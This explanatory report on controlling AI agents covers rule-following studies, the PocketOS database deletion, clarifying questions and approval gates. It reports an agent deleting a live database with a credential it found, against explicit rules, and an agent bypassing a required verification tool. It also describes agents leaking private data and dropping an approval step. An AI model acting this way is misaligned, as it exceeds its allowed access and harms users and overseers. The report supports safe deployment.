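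On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. Copilot had a higher average (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%).

Some of the split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to a single change, which can only give 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable changes, 86.2% were still at one of those extremes. Errors in the scripts are a bigger worry, and they make the 59.8% a rough figure. When the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand, only 67 correctly implemented the instruction. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which understates compliance. Others reported compliance when they found nothing to check, which overstates it.

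If the split is real, a deployer can test each written rule with little effort. Checking it against three or four past runs will be enough to spot a rule that the agent never follows.

The method can't measure whether an agent follows rules about process, which make up much of a knowledge scope. Running a checking tool, for example, leaves no trace in the finished code, and neither would consulting the company calendar first.

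*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) could test process rules because it recorded everything the agents did. It also addressed a problem in Voria and colleagues' figures, that an agent may comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. The study used a library of 642 rules to build 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the places where an agent finds instructions. Twelve models attempted every task three times, and 256 rules received a verdict.

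To find out what agents do by default, the researchers also ran tasks on nine models with the rule removed. They counted a behavior as the default if at least five models showed it. Where they lacked such evidence, they mostly relied on existing labels. Accuracy across models ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on rules that go against the default. Every model did worse on the latter, by 5.81 percentage points on average.

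This comparison understates the difference, because the score for all rules includes the rules against the default. If *p* is the share of verdicts that concern such rules, then:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{against}} = (1-p)\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{other}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{against}})$$

Here *p* is 19,449 of 37,616 verdicts, or about 52%. The average gap between rules that go against the default and all other rules is then roughly 5.81 / 0.48, or 12 points. The lower figure matters more to a deployer, who has little reason to write down a rule that the agent would follow anyway.

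Small failure rates also add up over a long list of rules. If failures were independent, an agent that followed each rule 85.9% of the time would follow all ten rules in a list in only about 22% of runs. The all-or-nothing pattern in Voria and colleagues' data suggests that failures probably aren't independent, but an agent will still rarely follow every rule in a long scope.

Most of the failures (77.1%) were omissions, in which the agent didn't do something a rule required, mainly because most of the rules were requirements. Agents broke rules that forbade or capped something only slightly less often (20.8%) than requirements (23.8%). These percentages depend heavily on the language model that judged most of the runs. In an earlier check, it agreed with human reviewers on 69% of verdicts. The gap for rules against the default was larger in the verdicts that came from fixed checks alone.

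A smaller experiment tested which of two conflicting instructions nine older models followed. Rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a project file and the user's message had about equal priority. The models tended to follow any of these over rules in the description of a tool or a skill (a reusable set of instructions). A knowledge scope therefore shouldn't go in a tool description. Even if it is in a project file, a careless sentence from the user may override it.

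### Rules that nobody wrote down

An agent can also fail to recognise a rule that a source contains. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code rewrite 12 features of a business system for shopping malls in a modern programming language. The agent had the complete old code and written guidance, but no human feedback. Beforehand, the engineer who maintains the system had listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations that the new version should reproduce.

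The agent reproduced 70% of them, from 92% for simple features to 47% for the most complex. Of the 100 failures, only six were bad implementations, and the rest were omissions. The agent mostly carried over rules that were explicit in the old code, such as a check for duplicate codes. It missed rules hidden in optional settings or search filters, such as a filter that removed invalid brands from a list by accepting only ID numbers above zero.

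The most worrying omission was in purchase requests. When the system's approval levels were switched on, the old version emailed the people who had to approve a request and kept it pending until they did. The new version saved the request without notifying anyone, so the agent had removed an approval step from the customer's own process.

This is one company's system. The same engineer ran the migrations and judged the results, though a second reviewer agreed on 149 of the 160 business rules. Alves and colleagues advise developers to state important restrictions instead of leaving the agent to infer them. Suppose the firm's old mailing program skipped customers in a dispute because of a filter someone added years ago. Listing that program as a source would probably not be enough, so the owner should write the rule into the scope.

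### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 when an agent deleted its live database in April 2026. The company had both written rules and a nearly unlimited credential. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, relays founder Jer Crane's account. The agent found a mismatched credential in the staging environment and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

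Crane said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Gizmodo identifies two apparent rules in the message the agent wrote when Crane asked it for an explanation: never guess, and never run destructive commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asks for them. The deletion didn't go through git, so only the first rule literally covered it, and the agent admitted in its message that it had guessed. That admission is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question.

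The agent had found the Railway token in an unrelated file. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, explains that customers can limit a token to one project, and even to one environment within it. This token covered the customer's whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

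A token limited to staging would have made the request fail, and a 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion. Neither protection requires the agent to understand what it is deleting. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing from Crane, though Crane described 30 hours of disruption. Both sides agree that the token was broad and that the deletion had no delay, but they disagree about blame. Crane criticised the lack of any confirmation step, while Railway's chief executive pointed to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything.

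A permission scope has to cover every credential the agent can find, including those the deployer didn't mean it to have. Before starting an agent that can run commands, the deployer should search the machine for stored tokens and remove them or limit what they can do. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't go rogue through it. That claim is too strong if the agent also has a command line and can reach an old token. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification tool by using a different tool.

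### How wide to make the scope

A narrow scope makes the agent ask more often and finish fewer tasks. *AgentAbstain* reports a similar trade-off among the models it tested. Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 79.0% of the tasks where it should have, and went ahead in 76.5% of the tasks it should have done. Gemini 3 Flash held back in 43.6% and went ahead in 91.7%. A deployer whose agent mostly writes drafts may reasonably prefer Gemini's pattern, since a person can still discard a bad draft.

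Written scopes also take computation to process. Voria and colleagues cite one earlier study in which context files were associated with 28.6% shorter running times, and another in which they raised costs by about 20% and changed the success rate only slightly. The evidence is too mixed to say whether the benefits of a typical file outweigh its costs, but it gives no reason to write a long one.

A wide scope lets the agent fill gaps with material unrelated to the task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that work across a user's email, calendar and to-do lists. Twelve of them leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average rate was 67.9%. Some agents picked up private items displayed next to the one they needed, or sent material to someone who shouldn't have had it. Others responded to a vague request by sharing a lot of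 personal detail. The scenarios target these failures, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, although people do give their assistants short, vague requests.

In the firm's case, an assistant that searches the owner's personal email for a contract date might also find a customer's message about an illness and mention it sympathetically in the renewal letter. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that neither fixed filters nor a list of sensitive details prepared in advance is enough to prevent such disclosures, because what an agent may share depends on the recipient and the purpose. The scope can at least state who may receive information from each source. For example, the assistant could quote a contract to the customer who signed it, but use the dispute list only in messages to the owner. Someone still has to read the drafts, since a permitted source can contain details that don't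 belong in the letter.

The firm can judge each source by how many questions it would help the assistant answer and what else it contains. The company calendar helps with a recurring question and contains little private information, so it belongs in the scope. The owner's personal email might occasionally help, but including it would expose years of correspondence, so it is better for the assistant to ask the owner.

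Slack suggests widening permissions gradually. The agent asks for confirmation of every new kind of action, and the user can choose "Always allow" for kinds that have gone well. But this choice covers all later actions of that kind, including unsafe ones. Even after twenty good merges, for example, merging the records of two business partners who share an email address would be a mistake. Widening the knowledge scope carries less risk. When the owner answers a question that will come up again, such as which quarter the firm means, the answer can go into the scope so the assistant doesn't need to ask again.

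## Getting the agent to ask before it decides

A scope can only contain answers somebody has already thought of. The agent has to raise other open decisions with a person, preferably before it changes anything. It can ask a clarifying question about a single point, write a plan for the whole task and wait for approval, or list the open decisions for the person to answer one by one.

A plan is the easiest of these to request, but a reader can easily miss the choices in it. The customer-list assistant's plan might include the step "find contracts ending between 1 October and 31 December", and an owner who skims it could overlook the misread quarter, just as in the list of tool calls. The owner is much less likely to miss a direct question about the quarter.

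### How a question reaches the user

If an agent puts a question in its closing message, the harness can't easily distinguish the question from a report of finished work. Many harnesses therefore give the model a dedicated tool for asking, such as AskUserQuestion in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model calls the tool with one or more multiple-choice questions, the application displays them, and the user's selections go back to the model. *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes a similar tool that always adds an "Other" field, since the right answer may not be among the agent's options. For example, the owner might want to write to everyone whose contract ends in the next 90 days.

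Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* separates clarifying questions from permission requests. A permission request concerns an action the agent has already chosen. If the owner allows an email to 41 customers, they also accept the dates the agent used to select those customers, perhaps without seeing the dates.

Sometimes the tool has the information that shows a question is necessary. The database may hold a second matching record that the agent's search never shows, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and the tool could then ask the user itself. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, calls this "elicitation". The server, which is the program that offers the tools, requests the user's input through the client, which is the application the user sees. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) defines a form mode, which collects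 structured answers, and a URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. Servers must use URL mode for passwords, access keys and payment details.

In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs more information responds to the client's call with a request for input. If the assistant tried to merge the two business partners, the firm's database could send a form like this, slightly simplified:

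```
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Same email address, different names. Merge?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "choice": { "type": "string",
                    "enum": ["keep separate", "merge"] }
      },
      "required": ["choice"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they closed the form without choosing. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard that connects agents to applications such as code editors, uses the same three responses. The deployer should decide in advance what the agent does in each case. For example, an agent that treats a closed form as agreement may merge the two partners when the owner closed the form only because they were busy.

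Some harnesses never show the user the agent's questions. In the forum thread *Cursor python sdk use*, a user of the coding tool Cursor learned that when a program starts the agent locally through Cursor's Python toolkit, Cursor automatically declines the agent's questions and hides them from the program. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn more generally that a protocol's specification doesn't show that products implement it properly. A deployer can check by giving the agent an obviously incomplete task and seeing whether a question reaches the user.

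### Whether agents notice that something is missing

A tool for asking the user questions is useless if the agent sees no reason to call it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ask when details are missing. They used 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each fix. A language model shortened each issue, leaving out details such as error messages. Each agent received either the full or the shortened version, along with an instruction about asking questions. The neutral instruction permitted questions, while the strongest told the agent that asking was critical to success.

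| Model | Gaps missed, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Gaps missed, strongest | Needless questions, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first and third columns show the share of shortened issues on which the agent asked no questions, and the other two show the share of full issues on which it asked anyway. With stronger encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything and DeepSeek ask less, and Qwen never asked. These are old models, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns. But the results are a good reason to test an instruction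 like "ask if anything is unclear" on the agent that will receive it.

In a second experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask the user questions, and a language model with the full issue played the user. Every model solved significantly more issues than it did from the shortened version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama reached 54%. Real users may be less patient and helpful than the simulated one, which could name the files that needed changing.

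The agents also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information with four questions per issue as Qwen did with six. The two Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

*ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, gives an example in which three agents were asked to "organize" a list. One asked whether that meant sorting it and, if so, in which order. Another took three turns to get to the order, and the third sorted the list by ID number without asking. According to *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026), a commentary on a similar benchmark, agents that write good code aren't necessarily good at asking questions.

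One remedy is to have a separate agent check for missing information. In *Ask or Assume* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested this on shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, with one agent editing the code while another watched for gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's summary of the study, adds that the model solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with full instructions.

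The pair asked questions in 68.8% of tasks. It solved 76.9% of the rest, while an agent unable to ask solved 77.6% of them, so not asking made little difference there. These figures imply that in the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved about 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent unable to ask. A second model, Kimi K2.6, asked in 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task, compared with Claude's 3.06 in the tasks where it asked. Both models solved 69.4% overall, so Kimi's extra questions gave it no advantage over Claude.

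### When an answer still helps

An agent that explores first asks better questions, but if it explores too long, it may build on a wrong guess before it asks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of getting missing information late. Their example is an agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. The agents in their experiments couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the run, from 10% to 90% of the way through. This separates the effect of timing from the agent's skill at asking.

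Their model of the problem starts from the work that the missing information affects. If *C(t)* is the share of actions up to time *t* that depend on it, then the value *V* of receiving it at that time has an upper limit:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

Information about the goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so *C* rises quickly and the answer soon loses its value. Information about an input, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps.

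On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with many tools, answers helped less the later they arrived. The score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. When the goal was missing, agents scored 0.40 with no answer and 0.78 with an answer 10% of the way through the task. At 30% the score was 0.50, a loss of about three quarters of the benefit, and by 70% an answer no longer helped. When an input was missing, agents scored 0.33 with no answer, and the benefit of an answer faded more slowly, with scores of 0.46 at 10% and 0.36 at 50%. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. In a code-repair benchmark, for instance, information about restrictions still helped at 90%.

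When the researchers let three models decide for themselves whether to ask questions in simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

The customer-list assistant should therefore finish its lookups and ask its questions before it starts merging. An agent also needs a way to pause in the middle of a task, because some gaps will appear only after the work has begun. *HiL Bench*, a test of when agents ask for help, deliberately includes obstacles of this kind.

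### Aporia's list of decisions

A deployer can make the agent search for open decisions as a separate step, rather than rely on it to notice each gap as it works. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a research prototype that does this for programmers. The programmer types a goal, such as controlling who can see what on a conference submission's page, and Aporia generates yes/no questions, such as whether to hide the reviewers' identities from the authors. It shows five at a time because test users found longer lists overwhelming. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code, and the programmer can add a comment to the answer.

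The answers go into a Decision Bank, a list that the programmer can edit at any time, including by adding decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. For each entry, Aporia writes a suite of automatic tests to check that the finished program behaves as decided. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, the agent changes the code and runs the tests. Each entry holds much of what a decision record needs, and it exists before the agent changes the code.

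Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers (eight students and six professionals) complete one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which mostly works from a written plan. Both tasks were open-ended additions to a conference-management program. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of tools and tasks.

With Aporia, the programmers made 2.99 times as many decisions (95% interval 2.69 to 3.32). This is partly because Aporia is designed to keep asking questions, and every answer counts as a decision. The researchers also had to divide the programmers' messages to Claude Code into decisions by hand, which involves some judgement.

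Comparing what the programmers believed with what their code did is more informative. After each task, they described the program's policies from memory, such as which users could see a paper's reviews, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code. On average, 4.7% of the described policies contradicted the code with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper. The programmers described 10 or 11 policies each, so there were only about seven contradictions with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The researchers estimate from their model that Aporia made a contradiction 79% less likely, with a 95% interval from 45% to 92%.

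Other comparisons showed no clear difference. The programmers' descriptions omitted an average of 1.71 of the program's behaviours with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. The omitted behaviours matter because they include choices the programmers may never have known about. The programmers also reported similar workloads with both tools, so there is no sign that the extra questions made the task feel harder, though a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

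The programmers had mixed opinions of the tests, rating their usefulness at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the Decision Bank and 4.1 for the questions. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests, and one found them too long to check. Some used the test names as a list of things to try by hand. People reviewing an agent's decisions will probably use a list they can skim more than a formal check they have to study.

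The study also shows that plans don't guarantee careful thought. Seven programmers began to doubt their designs only when they had to describe what they had built with Claude Code, and one of them admitted approving the plan too carelessly. Yes/no questions don't guarantee careful thought either. One programmer admitted clicking "yes" on some of Aporia's questions without thinking deeply, and four found some of the questions irrelevant. Aporia can also fail to ask an important question. Many of the programmers said they would use a tool like Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

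### When Claude Code pauses in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a much larger sample, drawn from real use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped in 500,000 turns and why users interrupted it in 500,000 cases. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
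|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
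| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly half of the stops, the agent asked the user to settle an open decision, either by offering a choice or by clarifying a request. Users also interrupted the agent to supply missing context, some of which it might have gotten earlier by asking.

In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The study can't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't. In controlled tests with known gaps in the instructions, such as Ji and colleagues' UnderSpecBench, most agents asked in fewer than half of the runs.

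As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Part of the change may come from the default settings, which require approval for each action until the user changes them. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

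Watching an agent work is reasonably effective for code, which people can test and usually restore. It would not have helped the firm's owner, because the assistant finished within minutes and nobody can recall a delivered letter. An agent has to ask before it takes actions like these.

### Keeping the number of questions down

Each question takes the user's attention from other work. *HiL Bench* warns that an agent asking fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. Irrelevant questions, like needless confirmations, can also lead people to answer "yes" out of habit.

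Most importantly, the agent should ask only if the answer would change what it does. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this idea to programming by collecting many possible questions and keeping those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it scored higher than three other methods with each of four models, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions.

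Decision theory has a name for the same idea, the value of information. In a simple version, suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* more than a right one, and a question costs *c*. The agent should ask if:

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant has misread the quarter, that correcting the letters would take an hour, and that the owner needs one minute to answer a question. Guessing would then lead to an average of 18 minutes of corrections, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is just as likely to pick the wrong template, but the owner can replace the template in a draft in two minutes, guessing would lead to an average of about 36 seconds of corrections, and the question isn't worth asking.

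The agent has to estimate *p*, which is difficult. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a threshold. A deployer could set a lower threshold for actions that are hard to undo. But a model that sees only one meaning of "this quarter" will give a low rating and go ahead. For actions with serious consequences, it is therefore safer to write questions that the agent must ask every time, such as whom to leave out of a mailing.

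If the assistant finishes its lookups first, it can also ask all its questions together and interrupt the owner only once. It should hold a question back only while the work in between doesn't depend on the answer, because answers about the goal quickly lost their value in Gulati and colleagues' experiments.

A default answer lets the user confirm a sensible choice quickly, or lets the agent continue if nobody responds. Defaults suit decisions that are easy to reverse. When a mistake would be hard to undo, a default encourages the careless "yes" that Aporia sometimes received, so the agent should wait for an explicit choice.

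### Three questions about the customer list

Suppose the firm has not yet written its knowledge scope, but an approval gate already holds the merges and letters. After its lookups, the assistant could send the owner this form. Its figures for customers in the financial quarter and for doubtful pairs are invented.

```
Customer list and renewal letters: 3 questions
No records change and no letters go out before you answer.

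1. Which quarter do you mean?
   ( ) Financial quarter, 1 Nov to 31 Jan: 38 customers
   ( ) Calendar quarter, 1 Oct to 31 Dec: 41 customers,
       including some whose contracts have already ended
   ( ) Other dates: ________
   No default.

2. Four of the 23 possible duplicates share an email address
   but have different names. What should happen to them?
   (x) Keep them separate
   ( ) Merge them
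   ( ) Show me each pair

3. Who should not get a letter, for example because of a
   dispute? The database does not list disputes.
   ( ) Leave out: ________
   ( ) Nobody
   No default.
```

The first question includes both sets of dates and the number of customers, so the owner can see what the choice changes. The second has a default because the firm can still merge the records later. The third has no default because the owner may be the only person who knows about a dispute. The firm should have the agent ask the third question for every mailing.

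The agent doesn't need to ask about the other nine decisions. Drafts, the approval gate and the changes to the tools handle most of them. Keeping inactive customers loses nothing, and the definition of a duplicate matters only for the four doubtful pairs, which the second question covers.

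## Having the agent propose changes that a person applies

Asking helps only with decisions the agent raises, and the assistant never noticed that it was choosing a quarter. A deployer can catch some of the decisions an agent doesn't raise by having it prepare the whole task for a person to approve before any change takes effect. This works only if the reviewer can see what matters in the proposal and the change that takes effect is the one they approved.

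### From proposal to applied change

Curiosity's *Change skills*, the documentation for an assistant that administers a search and AI workspace, describes the process in full:

1. **The agent prepares a change**, such as a new access rule. The system holds the draft in memory and leaves the workspace as it was.
2. **The system computes the effect.** It exports the live configuration and the draft in the same format and compares them. It also compiles any code, looks for exposed secrets and flags changes that would widen access. A draft that fails these checks can't go forward for approval.
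3. **The reviewer sees the difference** between before and after.
4. **The system records the approval** as a one-time token for the exact content the reviewer saw. If the proposal changes afterwards, the token no longer matches and the reviewer has to look at the new version.
5. **A separate agent applies the change.** Only this agent, the Operator, can write to the workspace. It repeats the checks, uses up the token and saves the change as a single step, which makes it easy to reverse.

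Because the system computes the comparison, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. The customer-list assistant described its work with the owner's phrase, "this quarter", but a computed list of recipients would have shown the actual contract dates.

Curiosity tests a change after applying it and rolls it back if the test fails. That order works for settings, but a firm can't take back a letter it has sent, so it has to run every check before sending.

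Reviewers often edit a proposal instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes recording the original, the edit, the result, the reviewer and the reason, plus a flag for whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision or replaced it. For example, a reviewer who fixes a typo in a letter keeps the agent's choice of recipients, but one who changes the dates overrules the agent. Without the flag, both look like approvals with edits.

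### Forms a proposal can take

| Form | What the agent prepares | In the customer-list task | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Finished text that someone else sends | Letters in the drafts folder | Customers who should have a draft and don't |
| Dry run | A report of what a command would do | A list of the merges the database would make | Changes to the data before the real run |
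| Diff | A comparison of before and after | Old and new versions of each record | Anything that stays the same |
| Pull request | Code changes that someone else adds to the main version | A new script for finding duplicates | What the script does to live data |
| Staged database change | New values that stay inactive until approval | Merged records marked as pending | Edits that colleagues make in the meantime |

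A comparison can reveal unexpected changes. In *Rasoi* (2026), developers used diagrams showing how an agent's edit had altered the structure of their code. One saw a "-1" in the legend and realised that the agent had removed something. Another learned that the edit involved a part of the system they hadn't thought relevant. These are individual accounts, so we can't tell from them how often people notice such changes.

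A pull request covers only the code the agent submits. The agent may also have run commands that leave no trace in that code, such as one that deletes a test database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, therefore recommends separate checks for code and for actions. It also recommends previewing what an action will change, but it leaves the hypothesis that previews improve decisions for others to test.

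*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a fuller package for the reviewer of a computer network change. Besides the diff, it includes the conditions that must hold beforehand, the completed checks, links to evidence, a plan for introducing the change in stages and the signs that should trigger a rollback. Stages would also help with letters. If the firm sends ten and waits a day before sending the rest, a wrong date noticed in that time reaches only ten customers.

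### One action, a batch or a plan

Suppose a larger firm with the same financial year gives its assistant the same instruction on the same day. The firm's database holds 2,400 records. The assistant proposes to merge 130 of them into other records and has drafted 180 renewal letters. (All numbers for this firm are invented.) If the owner had to approve each merge and each letter, the 310 approvals would take about an hour and three quarters at 20 seconds each.

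Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause for approval while running. Most of the 15 ask about a single command or tool call. Users see this kind of request most often, but it gives them the least information, often only the raw command or less. A few systems offer a diff of a file edit or a plan for the whole task.

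A plan is easy to correct, but it contains no results to check. Approving all 180 letters at once is quick, but the owner could miss a bad letter. A better approach is to group items for approval according to the decision behind them. The date range determines every letter, so the owner can check it carefully once. Of the 130 merges, suppose 118 join records with the same name and email address, and 12 join records with different names. The owner can approve the 118 together and decide the 12 individually.

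The merges should come first, because a customer with two records might otherwise get two letters. Curiosity's batches also apply each change after the ones it depends on, and they exclude changes that widen access, which need their own approval.

Products also reduce the number of requests by remembering answers. Wang and colleagues found that the most common method was an "always allow" option, like the one Slack suggests, and they consider it the worst for long-term security. Only two of the systems offered a way to narrow the agent's permissions again. Another method lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and ask only when it needs to go outside. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. RTBAS, a research prototype, asks only when it estimates that an action is risky. In its tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's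 usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

The popularity of human approval is weak evidence that it is more reliable than automatic checks, because a prompt is also easy to build and shifts responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues infer greater reliability from a survey that counted what products offer, but people do approve proposals without noticing errors. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a design for shared data systems that limits how many flagged changes one person may approve in a given period. The rest wait in a queue whose length everyone can see, so others can tell when a reviewer is overloaded.

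### Sorting changes by reversibility and reach

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) names five things that should determine how far to automate an action: the harm if it goes wrong, whether someone can undo it, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. The paper ranks reversibility first, since an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

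Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade tool calls from R0, which changes nothing, to R4, which cannot be undone. R1 requires that the system has a full record of the previous state, that whoever made the change can restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the new state. R2 allows a small, acceptable difference after recovery. R3 is the default for destructive actions that stay inside a closed system. Any message meant for outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete it later. Unclassified tools are also R4.

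Undoing a change can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let another writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In the firm's case, restoring a customer record after a bad merge could erase a phone number that a colleague added the next day.

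Tools often come with labels that mark them as read-only or destructive, but a deployer shouldn't sort actions by these labels alone. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels of 481 tools into the classes used in their own registry, and 118 differed from the class the registry gave. The registry's ratings may also be wrong. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 matched the review.

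Sorting by reversibility may not reduce the number of approvals. The researchers replayed 1,209 ordinary runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking before every call that changes something would have produced 1,895 approval requests, and their method would have produced 1,904. Their method covered all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for asking before every change, but it covered the other 11 only because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

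Some changes allow a middle course, in which the agent acts and a person has a limited time to cancel. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a trade within its cancellation window as partly reversible, an update to a customer database as reversible, and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. A window helps only if somebody checks the change before the window closes, because the change stands unless someone cancels it. For email, the window also has to come before delivery. The firm could hold letters in an outbox for an hour, but if the owner is travelling, they will go out unread.

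Reach matters as well. Sending one letter and sending 180 are equally irreversible, but a mistake in the date range affects all 180 customers. The firm might set its gates like this:

| Change | Can the firm undo it? | Reach | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes | Nobody outside the firm | None |
| Merge records with the same name and email address | Mostly, from the archived record | One customer each | One approval for the batch, then 30 days to undo |
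| Merge records with different names | Mostly, until someone acts on the merged record | Two customers each | A person decides each pair |
| Send the letters | No | 180 customers | A person approves before sending |

### A person, a rule or a model at the gate

Rules can handle some requests so that a person doesn't have to answer every one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules forbidding certain actions, then rules allowing others, and sends whatever is left to a person. Rules are predictable, but they can only test what the system records. For example, a rule can stop a merge when the names differ, but it can't check whether two people with the same email address are business partners.

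A model can judge cases that no rule covers, as one does in Claude Code's auto mode. Wang and colleagues object that hidden instructions that mislead the agent might also mislead the model checking it. A checking model also lacks facts that only the owner knows, such as which customers are in a dispute. It can still do useful preparation. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, agents read the code changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. An engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to post the review. The platform recorded all of this as a single approval, which doesn't show how much the engineer had read.

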